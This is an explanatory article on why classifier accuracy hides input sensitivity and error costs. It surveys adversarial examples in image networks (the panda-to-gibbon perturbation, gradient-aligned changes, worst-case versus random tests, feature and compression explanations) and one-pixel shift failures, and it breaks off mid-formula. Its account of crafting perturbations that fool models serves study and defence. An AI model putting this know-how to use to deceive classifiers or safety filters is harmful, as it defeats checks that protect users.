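# Input sensitivity and error costs: why accuracy alone cannot judge a model

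## Classifiers, small input changes and what accuracy counts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might label a photograph "panda" or "school bus", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from labelled examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. People who build or buy a classifier usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly, which counts every error equally. Accuracy is useful and easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to whether a trivial change to the input would change the answer, and to how much harm the errors do.

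The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then raised or lowered the numbers that make up the image by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two photos look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When given only the added pattern, it gave the label "nematode", with 8.2% confidence. Because GoogLeNet's confidence was higher for the altered photo, anyone using confidence to detect errors would have trusted the wrong answer more than the right one.

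### From an input to an answer

A network receives a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, which it passes through a series of layers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes each unit in a layer as multiplying the numbers it receives by weights fixed in training, adding up the results and a constant, and, in the most common design, replacing a negative total with zero. The survey's toy network has two inputs. When the inputs are 0 and 1, the three units of the next layer compute 1, −2 and 1, which become 1, 0 and 1. The layer after that turns these into 3, 0 and 8 by the same rule. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. A final step often rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. GoogLeNet's 57.7% is one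 of these rescaled scores.

The margin is the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. If "panda" scores 4.1 and "gibbon" 3.8, the margin is 0.3. The margin is zero where two classes tie for the top score, and the inputs at which this happens form the decision boundary, where the answer switches from one class to another. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) measure how secure an answer is by the length of the shortest change to the input that reaches this boundary. This length is in units of input, while the margin is in units of score. If the scores change steeply as the input changes, a small change can reach the boundary even when the margin is wide.

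In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) trained a standard linear classifier on five numbers, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The trained model multiplies its input by 0.932, subtracts 0.647, and predicts class 1 if the result is zero or more. Its accuracy on the five numbers is 100%. But its boundary lies at about 0.695, so the training point 0.7 scores only 0.005, and changing that input to 0.69 flips the prediction.

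Whether that is a fault depends on the correct answer for 0.69, which five data points do not settle. Izza and Marques-Silva also prove that on continuous inputs, every classifier with more than one possible answer flips somewhere, however small the permitted change, because there are always inputs right beside a boundary. Since some flips are unavoidable, the reasonable demand is that the boundary should not run between two inputs that have the same correct answer.

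### The two kinds of error

Many classifiers answer a yes-or-no question by producing a single score. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as "yes". In the invented example below, a model inspects photos of 1,000 welds for cracks, and 50 of the welds have one.

| | Crack | No crack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "crack" | 40 | 30 | 70 |
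| Model answers "no crack" | 10 | 920 | 930 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model is right on 40 cracked welds and 920 sound ones, so its accuracy is 96%. The 30 false alarms are false positives, and the 10 missed cracks are false negatives. Recall is the share of true cases that the model catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of true cases in the population on which the model is used, here 5%. At that prevalence, a model that always answered "no crack" would be 95% accurate, so 96% is less impressive than it sounds. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten missed cracks but would normally add false alarms.

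Doctors call recall "sensitivity", which makes it easy to confuse with input sensitivity. A medical test with 80% sensitivity catches 80% of the people who have the disease, so higher is better. Input sensitivity is how readily a model's answer changes when its input changes in a way that should not matter, so it should be low. A model that inspects welds could have excellent recall and still have very high input sensitivity.

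### Random, ordinary and worst-case changes

A variant of an input is a changed version that has the same correct answer. Examples include the panda photo with its invisible alteration and a question reworded without changing its meaning. One large family of image variants is called common corruptions. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes these as changes that affect how an image looks but not what it shows, and that nobody designed to fool a network.

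How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on how the altered inputs are chosen. Fawzi and colleagues model a random change by picking a direction in the space of all possible images, with every direction equally likely, and moving along it until the answer changes. Faint static on a sensor is roughly this kind of change. An ordinary change is one that occurs in normal use. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built test sets from such changes, including motion blur, fog, frost on the lens, JPEG compression and a scene that slides sideways one pixel at a time. A worst-case change is the most damaging one that an opponent could choose, within a stated limit, against the particular model under attack.

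For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues proved that a random change must typically be about √*d* times as large as the worst-case change to alter the answer, where *d* is how many numbers make up the input. For a small colour photo of 150,528 numbers, that factor is roughly 390. They extended the result to networks whose boundaries do not bend too sharply, and found that it fitted the image networks of the time well. They also considered an opponent who can search only within a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions. In the linear case, this opponent needs a change only ten times as large as the worst-case change. A model can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still be vulnerable to someone who looks for its weak spots, even if they can search only a small share of the dimensions.

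*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary changes, such as those in lighting, weather, background colour or rotation, do not fit the mathematical form in which researchers usually state the worst case, a small number added to each pixel value. Ordinary changes are therefore not simply milder versions of the worst case. Shifting a photo one pixel to the left leaves it looking the same but greatly changes the pixel values along sharp edges. A defence against small additions is therefore not guaranteed to work against fog or a tilted camera, though it may help. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence made predictions considerably steadier under ordinary changes, even though attackers had already found a way around it.

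Each kind of change has its own measures. In these measures, *f(x)* is the model's answer to input *x*, *y* is the correct answer, *v* is a change that produces a variant, and P is the share of inputs for which the statement in brackets is true.

| Measure | Definition | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P[*f(x)* = *y*] | Right on the original input |
| Average accuracy under change | P[*f(v(x))* = *y*], averaged over *v* | Right on a randomly drawn variant |
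| Consistency | P[*f(v(x))* = *f(x)*], averaged over *v* | Same answer as before, right or wrong |
| Worst-case accuracy | P[*f(v(x))* = *y* for every *v* in a stated set] | Right on all the variants |

Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed using the two averaged measures alongside accuracy. Consistency is useful only when the model is also correct. The definition of consistency does not include the correct answer *y*, so a model that labels every photo "panda" is perfectly consistent.

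Averaged measures and worst-case accuracy can also give opposite results for the same model. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose leaderboard covers 229 trained models, distinguishes worst-case testing, which checks whether any damaging example exists, from probabilistic testing, which estimates how likely the model is to stay correct under random change. If a model gets all but one of a million variants of a photo right, that photo counts as a failure in worst-case accuracy but barely lowers the average. Which measure to use depends on whether anyone has a reason to look for the variant that fails. Spammers have a reason to look for messages that get past a spam filter, but few people have a reason to fool a program that sorts holiday photos.

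### How researchers found the effect

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, just after neural networks had become the best image classifiers available. They used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and succeeded with an image close to the original for every sample they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of the day, labelled altered photos of quite different things "ostrich". On handwritten digits, chosen changes with a standard deviation of 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as strong, left it at 51%.

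The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training data, which suggests that the problem was not an accident of one network's training. A larger test set would not have exposed it, because test images come from the same source as training images. That source very rarely produces the damaging alterations, even though nearly every ordinary image can be turned into one by a small change.

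Goodfellow and colleagues, whose panda paper first circulated in December 2014, showed that a simple calculation could find such alterations. They changed the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of the range from black to white, which left the digits easy for people to read. A type of network that made errors on fewer than 1% of the normal digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a much simpler model that only had to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, so depth and complexity were not the cause. They attributed the errors to many tiny changes that each push a score the same way and together shift it a lot. They compared networks with excellent test scores to a "Potemkin village", because such networks work well on naturally occurring data but not on other inputs.

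More than a decade of work on defences has helped but has not closed the gap. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photos in ten classes. A conventionally trained network had an accuracy of 94.78%, but its worst-case accuracy was 0% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. A network trained to withstand such changes had a worst-case accuracy of 71.07%. That figure is an upper limit, because testers cannot try every permitted change. They run the strongest known attacks, and a better attack may lower the figure. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

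### What accuracy leaves out

The weld inspector's 96% accuracy comes from one photo of each weld. The figure would be the same whether half of those photos or none of them lay so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different camera angle would change the model's answer. The test can't distinguish these cases because it includes only one version of each weld photo. Distinguishing them requires testing variants, and someone has to decide which variants to use and how many.

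The 96% accuracy figure also gives all forty errors equal weight. If the model instead missed 30 cracks and raised 10 false alarms, accuracy would stay the same, but recall would fall from 80% to 40%. A false alarm means an inspector has to look again, while a missed crack may stay in a pipeline until it bursts. Anyone who cares about that difference has to choose a weight for each kind of error.

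These gaps are separate, and fixing one can leave the other unchanged. A model may give the same answer on every variant of every photo and still miss most of the cracks. Another may have the balance of errors its owner wants, then lose it when the factory changes its cameras. But both gaps depend on the threshold. A yes-or-no model's answer flips when its score crosses the threshold, so an owner who moves the threshold to catch more cracks also changes which welds have scores close enough to it for a small input change to flip the answer.

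## Why a small change can flip a network's answer

An answer flips when another class's score overtakes the winner's. In the invented scores for the panda photo, "panda" had 4.1 and "gibbon" 3.8, a margin of 0.3. Changing one pixel value slightly moves both scores a little, which can widen or narrow the margin. If the margin changes at a rate of −2 for some pixel value, raising that value by 0.01 narrows the margin by 0.02. The gradient of the margin is the list of these rates, one for each number in the input.

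When the change is small, the effects of the separate numbers nearly add up:

*new margin ≈ old margin + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d*

Here δ₁ is the change to the first number, g₁ is its rate, and *d* is how many numbers the input contains. The answer flips when the sum is negative and larger in size than the old margin. This is a first-order approximation, because it treats the rates as fixed while the input changes. The formula is exact for a linear classifier, whose rates are fixed, but in a network the rates change with the input, so the formula becomes less accurate as the change grows. The calculation also has to cover every rival class, since a class in third place can overtake the winner before the runner-up does if its score rises faster.

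### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier takes the 10,000 pixel values of a 100-by-100 grey photo, and every rate is either 0.01 or −0.01. Each value may change by 0.01. Someone who knows the rates can choose the sign of each change so that it narrows the margin. Each change then narrows the margin by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all 10,000 together narrow it by 1.0.

If a coin toss decides each sign instead, most of the contributions cancel out. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size is 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01. The aligned change has a hundred times the effect, even though both changes alter every pixel by the same amount. The ratio is √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. Fawzi and colleagues proved this result for linear classifiers.

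| Numbers in the input | Movement from an aligned change | Typical movement from a random change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

With 10,000 input pixels and a margin of 0.5, an aligned change of 0.005 per pixel is enough to reach the boundary. A typical random change would have to be about 0.5 per pixel to move the margin that far.

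Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the panda error to this aligned sum. The table exaggerates how fast the sum grows in real networks, because designers usually start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proved that in many standard designs the effect of an aligned change grows with √*d* at the start of training. In the paper's experiments, continuing to train after the training error had stopped falling sometimes improved test accuracy but severely damaged robustness, because the last few points of accuracy required much steeper gradients.

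### A guaranteed safe distance

The first-order formula is only approximate for a network, so it cannot guarantee that an answer will hold. A guarantee needs a limit on how steep the network can be anywhere. The Lipschitz constant *L* of the margin is the smallest number for which

*|margin at x − margin at x′| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)*

for every pair of inputs. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the summed squared changes. To flip the answer, a change must bring the margin down to zero. A change of length *r* can lower it by at most *L* × *r*, so no change shorter than margin ÷ *L* can flip the answer, provided that *L* holds for the gap between every pair of classes.

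In the linear example, *L* is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so a margin of 0.5 guarantees a safe distance of 0.5. The aligned change of 0.005 per pixel has a length of exactly 0.5, so for a linear classifier the guaranteed distance could not be any larger.

For a deep network the guarantee is usually much weaker. Each layer has a spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) explains that multiplying the layers' norms gives a limit on how much the whole network can stretch a change, and that the step that replaces negative totals with zero never increases this limit. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the limit is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a margin of 0.5 guarantees a safe distance of only about 0.0005. The real safe distance may be far larger, because a change reaches the limit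 only if it enters every layer in exactly the direction that the layer stretches most.

The formula also shows that a large margin alone does not guarantee a large safe distance. Multiplying all the weights in the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times as large and pushes the stated confidence towards 100%, but it also multiplies *L* by ten, so the safe distance stays the same.

### Why random tests miss the worst case

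A natural way to test a network is to add random noise to each photo many times and count how often the network's answer flips. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how much such a test overlooks. They split three collections of small images into two-class tasks, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a network for each. For every image, they followed the gradient to search for a change that fooled the network, and recorded the change's length if they found one. They then tried 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times that length, and counted the network as fooled on that image if any of them flipped its answer. They also ran the search, and the random test at ten times the length, on ResNet50, an existing network that sorts ImageNet photos into 1,000 classes.

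| Test images | Numbers per image | Search succeeded | Random, up to 2× | Random, up to 5× | Random, up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

The random columns cover only images for which the search had found a change that flips the network's answer. Even random changes twice as long as that one flipped the answer for fewer than one image in 250.

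Sutton and colleagues proved that near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs, *d*, grows. A random change is spread over all *d* directions, so typically only about 1/√*d* of its length points toward the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image √*d* is about 55, so a change ten times as long as the distance to the boundary typically covers less than a fifth of that distance. If each image had just one flat boundary, at the distance the search found, trying 2,000 such changes on each image would fool about one image in 30,000. In fact they fooled four in ten, so many of the images must have had other boundaries nearby, or a closer one that the search missed.

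A modest gap between the images and the boundary is enough to hide a classifier's sensitivity from random tests, even though a small change aimed at the boundary is still easy to find. When Sutton and colleagues analysed a classifier whose typical inputs lie closer and closer to the boundary as *d* grows, random changes kept exposing its sensitivity.

### Networks that are nearly linear

The gradient argument applies to any classifier, but it doesn't explain why training produces networks whose boundaries lie so close to ordinary photos. Researchers disagree about the reason.

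Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can flip a network's answer because networks are too linear. Designers favour nearly linear parts because these make training easier. When the researchers steadily altered an image of a handwritten 4 in the damaging direction, the ten class scores changed in almost straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. If damaging changes fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets, it is less surprising that several networks misclassify the same altered image.

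They also altered digits to fool a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The same figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which gives a high score only to inputs close to a stored pattern. This network misread 55.4% of digits altered in this way, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

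A ReLU network, the common design that replaces negative totals with zero, divides the space of inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered copy did not share a region, and that the damaging direction crossed more regions than a random one did. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation, but it refutes only the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. Scores can still change in nearly a straight line across many regions if the slope changes little at each crossing, as they appear to in the plots of the handwritten 4.

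A different objection is that linearity alone does not explain why small changes flip an answer. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Tanay and Griffin found classes of images for which linear classifiers have no such weak spots. The direction in which a classifier is steep must therefore matter too, and that direction depends on what the classifier has learned from the data.

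### Patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that small changes flip a network's answer because the network has learned real patterns that people ignore. The paper defines a feature as any calculation that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an opponent has made the worst permitted change to the input. "Has ears" would be a robust feature for recognizing cats. A faint texture might predict "cat" just as reliably, but its correlation with the label might reverse when every pixel changes slightly. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the ears over the texture.

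To test this, they took CIFAR-10 training photos, picked a new class at random for each, and altered each photo very slightly until a trained network gave it that class. They then relabelled the photos to match, so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person, with an obvious dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these photos alone and tested it on normal photos with correct labels.

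The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes and 95.3% for normal training. Since the visible content of the training photos had no useful relation to their labels, the network must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also worked on normal photos of cats and dogs. In a harder version, every photo of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify normal photos. Accuracy on those photos was still 43.7%.

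Ilyas and colleagues concede that a little robust information may leak into the alterations in the random version. Leakage could not easily explain the 43.7%, because robust information would lower the score in the version that produced it. In a separate experiment, they built a training set containing mainly the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness, which shows that part of the problem lies in the data.

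They also argue that one altered image fools several networks because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. When they trained five network designs on the relabelled photos, the designs that learned the most were also fooled most often by images altered to fool the original network.

The features cannot explain every change that flips a network's answer. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed such changes that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and calls the kind that the features don't explain "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

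### Errors in noisy images

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether the nearby errors should surprise anyone, given how often networks fail on noisy photos. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise fixes the distance to the boundary exactly:

*distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left, about −2.33 for 1%. If a classifier gets 1% of copies wrong when σ is 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photo lies 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, from the original, more than twenty times as far as the nearest error.

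A test that finds no errors among noisy copies of a photo does not rule out an error much closer to the original. If none of 2,000 noisy copies produces an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.15%. By the same formula, a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 photos with an error rate of 0.15% would still have an error nearly nineteen times closer to the original photo than the noisy copies are.

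Networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula roughly predicted the distance to the nearest error they could find for most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images they tested. For one panda photo, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong class can make a photo look much safer than it is.

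Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem that holds for a classifier with a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem covers the noisy copies, not the clean photo, so a network could in principle keep errors away from the clean photo while failing in noise. They found a digit classifier that came close to this. It had become more robust to small worst-case changes without improving in noise.

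Adversarial errors differ from the mistakes networks make on ordinary test photos. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial visual task with a known boundary between classes. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, where people also find the task hard, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, often on easy images. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only altered images that the task itself could have produced, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, so most of the damaging changes had led to images the task would never produce. This is compatible with the noise account, since random noise also leads away from the images a network learned from.

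### Limits tied to high dimension

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares neural networks with an ideal classifier, which gives each input the class of the nearest known example. The paper proves something narrower than the University of Iowa (2026) claimed when it announced the work in February. The university said its researchers had found mathematical evidence that neural networks are "fundamentally limited" on high-dimensional data, meaning inputs with many numbers, and that this explains why even the most advanced AI systems are easy to trick.

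In one of their cases, each input is the sum of *d* random patterns, each with a plus or minus sign, and the correct label is the sign of the last pattern. To score every combination correctly, a linear network has to ignore the other patterns, so it can use only the part of the last pattern that no mixture of the others can reproduce. Each pattern has a length of about √*d*, but that part has a length of about 1 however large *d* is. A change of about this length flips the network's answer, while the ideal classifier can withstand changes whose length grows with √*d*. The network is therefore roughly 1/√*d* times as robust as the ideal classifier.

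Gao and colleagues call this loss feature compression. The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which gives the example of a digit classifier that reduces 784 pixel values to ten numbers. The newer paper also gives a good argument that linearity isn't the full explanation. Both the network and the ideal classifier tolerate random changes about √*d* times larger than worst-case ones, but the ideal classifier tolerates much larger changes of both kinds. The ratio therefore can't explain why networks are more fragile than they need to be.

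The experiments support the mechanism better than they support the size of the effect. Gao and colleagues trained 50 linear networks with 12 inputs and analysed the 18 that classified all the training data correctly and had weights close to those the theory assumes. On average, these networks flipped after 36% of the change that the ideal classifier would need, close to the predicted 33%. They also tested an image network published in 2017 on four photos of English springer spaniels. The changes that flipped its answer were 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest photo of an Afghan hound. Two dog photos differ in pose and background as well as breed, so half that distance probably overstates what an ideal classifier would need. For photos of this size, 1/√*d* would be below 0.3%. The gap is real, but four photos are too few to confirm the formula.

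Most of the proofs concern linear networks and random data. For other networks, the paper treats the scores as linear close to one input and models the gradients as random, leaving more general data, designs and training methods to future work. The same group's short abstract has a more careful title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. Mathematically, not every network has to be this fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network with a hidden layer can represent a robust classifier, though training may not find it.

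Salvatore and colleagues give another argument based on dimension. They collected images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimated how many independent directions those images vary in. For a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photos of a class vary in about 20 at most. If the region the network confidently labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, every photo of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had confident regions with fewer dimensions, as this argument predicts, though even the most robust had about 250.

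They collected the images by starting from random static and adjusting it until the network was confident. For a fragile network, very little adjustment is enough, so the result is still almost pure static, which varies in every direction. The link between robustness and dimension therefore comes partly from how they collected the images. The link may still describe the geometry correctly, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

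### Which explanations can hold together

Several of these explanations imply that weak spots get closer, relative to random noise, as inputs get larger, so finding that pattern in another network would not help us choose among them. The relabelling experiment is more informative. A second network learned about real cats from the damaging changes, which it could not have done if they were only accidents in the first network's weights. But Nakkiran's damaging changes do not use predictive patterns, so neither explanation can cover every case.

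If fragile features in the data were the only cause, a network trained without them should be robust. Gao and colleagues cite later work in which networks trained on robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. This suggests a further cause in the networks themselves. One candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so that the features interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, they report only the second effect, that training it to be robust altered its superposition. They say that researchers still have no consensus on the basic mechanism.

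The feature and compression accounts can be combined. In the example with *d* patterns, the leftover part of the last pattern is a useful but fragile feature, because it predicts the label perfectly but a tiny change can reverse it. It is also part of the full pattern that the ideal classifier uses. Gao and colleagues conclude that removing such features from the data would discard something a robust classifier may need. The noise account is compatible with both, since it predicts how far away the errors should be but not which patterns cause them.

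Controlled experiments in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) also point to more than one cause: linearity, the geometry of the classes, and the rule that a network's class probabilities must add up to one, which leaves no way to answer "none of these". Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the effect of this rule when they gave a digit network random noise. The network assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, but in only 68% when it scored each digit independently.

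These explanations all concern small additions to each number in an input. Shifting a photo sideways is a different kind of change, and it can flip the answer partly because of how image networks sample the picture. Rewording a question replaces whole words, so its effect on a language model needs a separate explanation.

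## Ordinary changes to images: shifts, noise and blur

A small change to an image can flip a model's answer even when nobody searched for a change that would do so. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures, whether an image contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered "yes". When they moved the picture two pixels to the left, a barely visible change, the answer became "no". Many other small shifts also changed the answer. The model's probabilities swung widely from one shift to the next, so the answer did not flip merely because "yes" and "no" were nearly tied.

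### How sampling breaks a shift

A convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge or an eye, and the network records the response at every position. If the image shifts one pixel to the left, the responses shift with it and their sum stays the same. A network that adds up each filter's responses before choosing a label should therefore choose the same label wherever the pattern appears.

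This reasoning fails once the network discards some of the positions. To save computation, most convolutional networks have several downsampling steps, which might keep only every second response. In the table below, a filter responds at a single position, and then the picture moves one step to the left. The blurred rows come from Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

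| | Before the shift | After the shift | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses at all seven positions | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Every second position kept | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Responses blurred first | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Blurred, then every second position kept | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Values below 5 then set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

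In the second row, a one-pixel shift determines whether the later layers receive any sign of the eye. This kind of error is called aliasing. The sampling theorem says that samples capture a signal only if there are at least two of them for each cycle of its fastest variation, and a lone spike varies too fast for that. Blurring spreads the spike over its neighbours, so the sampled values add up to 8 with or without the shift. But networks also replace low values with zero, which can bring the difference back, as the last row shows.

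The effects of repeated downsampling multiply. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks Azulay and Weiss tested, ends up keeping one position in 60 along each side of the picture. They therefore expect its output to be exactly unchanged for only one in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

### How often one pixel matters

Earlier reports gave examples of such failures, and Azulay and Weiss measured how common they were. They showed six networks 1,000 ImageNet photos each, moved every photo by one pixel, and counted how often the top label changed. When they cut a square out of the photo and moved the square, the label changed for 5% to 14% of photos in the five networks for which they give exact figures. When they shrank the photo and moved it on a black background, the label changed for 11% to 29%. They used the same small shift for every photo and did not search for one that would change the label.

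The networks had trained on randomly placed crops, so they had processed many shifted photos. Azulay and Weiss argue that the networks learned to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble the training photos, which are less varied than they might seem. Nearly every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet, for example, appears in a close-up with its face in the centre. For test photos very similar to the training set, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label. For the least typical photos, it changed the label nearly 30% of the time, which also helps explain why the networks did so badly on the small photos on black backgrounds.

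Adding a blur before each downsampling step helped, but the label still changed about 15% of the time for small photos on a black background. A network with no downsampling never changed its label on the tiny CIFAR-10 photos, and it was about as accurate as a similar network with downsampling. However, this design needs too much computation for photos of normal size.

### A camera that turns slightly

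Many shift tests, including the one with the butterflies, use a cyclic shift, in which the pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene instead leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this by resizing each photo to 256 by 256 pixels and moving a 224 by 224 crop within it. They used 1,000 ImageNet photos in which the main object stays inside every possible crop.

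They measured consistency under random shifts within a limit. They also used a stricter measure, the share of photos whose output stays the same under every shift within that limit. Neither measure depends on whether the output is correct.

Shifman and Weiss applied both measures to the label and to the network's internal representation, the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers from which the last layer calculates the label. To judge whether a shift changed the representation meaningfully, they used the representation to find the most similar picture among about 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether the original and shifted photos had the same match. The table gives their results for one-pixel shifts, in percent.

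| Model | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Match, random shift | Match, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNext-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| open-CLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |
| AFC | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 95.1 |

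DINOv2 and open-CLIP learned from huge collections of images, and AFC's design makes it immune to cyclic shifts. Open-CLIP assigns labels differently, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with the others'. DINOv2 has the highest accuracy in the table. Its label survives the worst one-pixel shift for 93.5% of photos, but its match survives for only 62.4%. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures fall to 84.2% for the label and 26.9% for the match.

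The nearest match changes more often than the label because the matching test divides the space of representations more finely. There are 1,000 labels, and the representation of a golf ball can move anywhere within one large region without changing its label. The matching test divides that region among some 1,300 pictures of golf balls, many of them nearly alike, so a small movement can easily change which picture is nearest. A changed match therefore doesn't show that the representation moved far. A program that only needs the label can ignore most of these changes. But photo search and many other programs use the representation directly, so a steady label on ImageNet is little evidence that they will work reliably.

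### Choosing the same crop every time

The last row of the table shows a repair that needs no retraining. Shifman and Weiss score every smaller crop within the photo and pass only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the camera turns slightly, that crop is usually still in the photo, shifted by one pixel. Its pixels are the same, so its score is too, and the network usually receives exactly the same input as before.

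The scoring rule does not have to find the object. Even a fixed random pattern works, provided that the score depends only on the pixels in the crop and is equally likely to peak anywhere in the photo. The repair fails only if the best crop lies so close to the edge that a shift removes it, or if a shift brings in a new crop with a higher score. Counting these cases gives a guarantee:

*share of photos that survive the worst shift ≥ ((m − 2Δ) ÷ (m + 2Δ))²*

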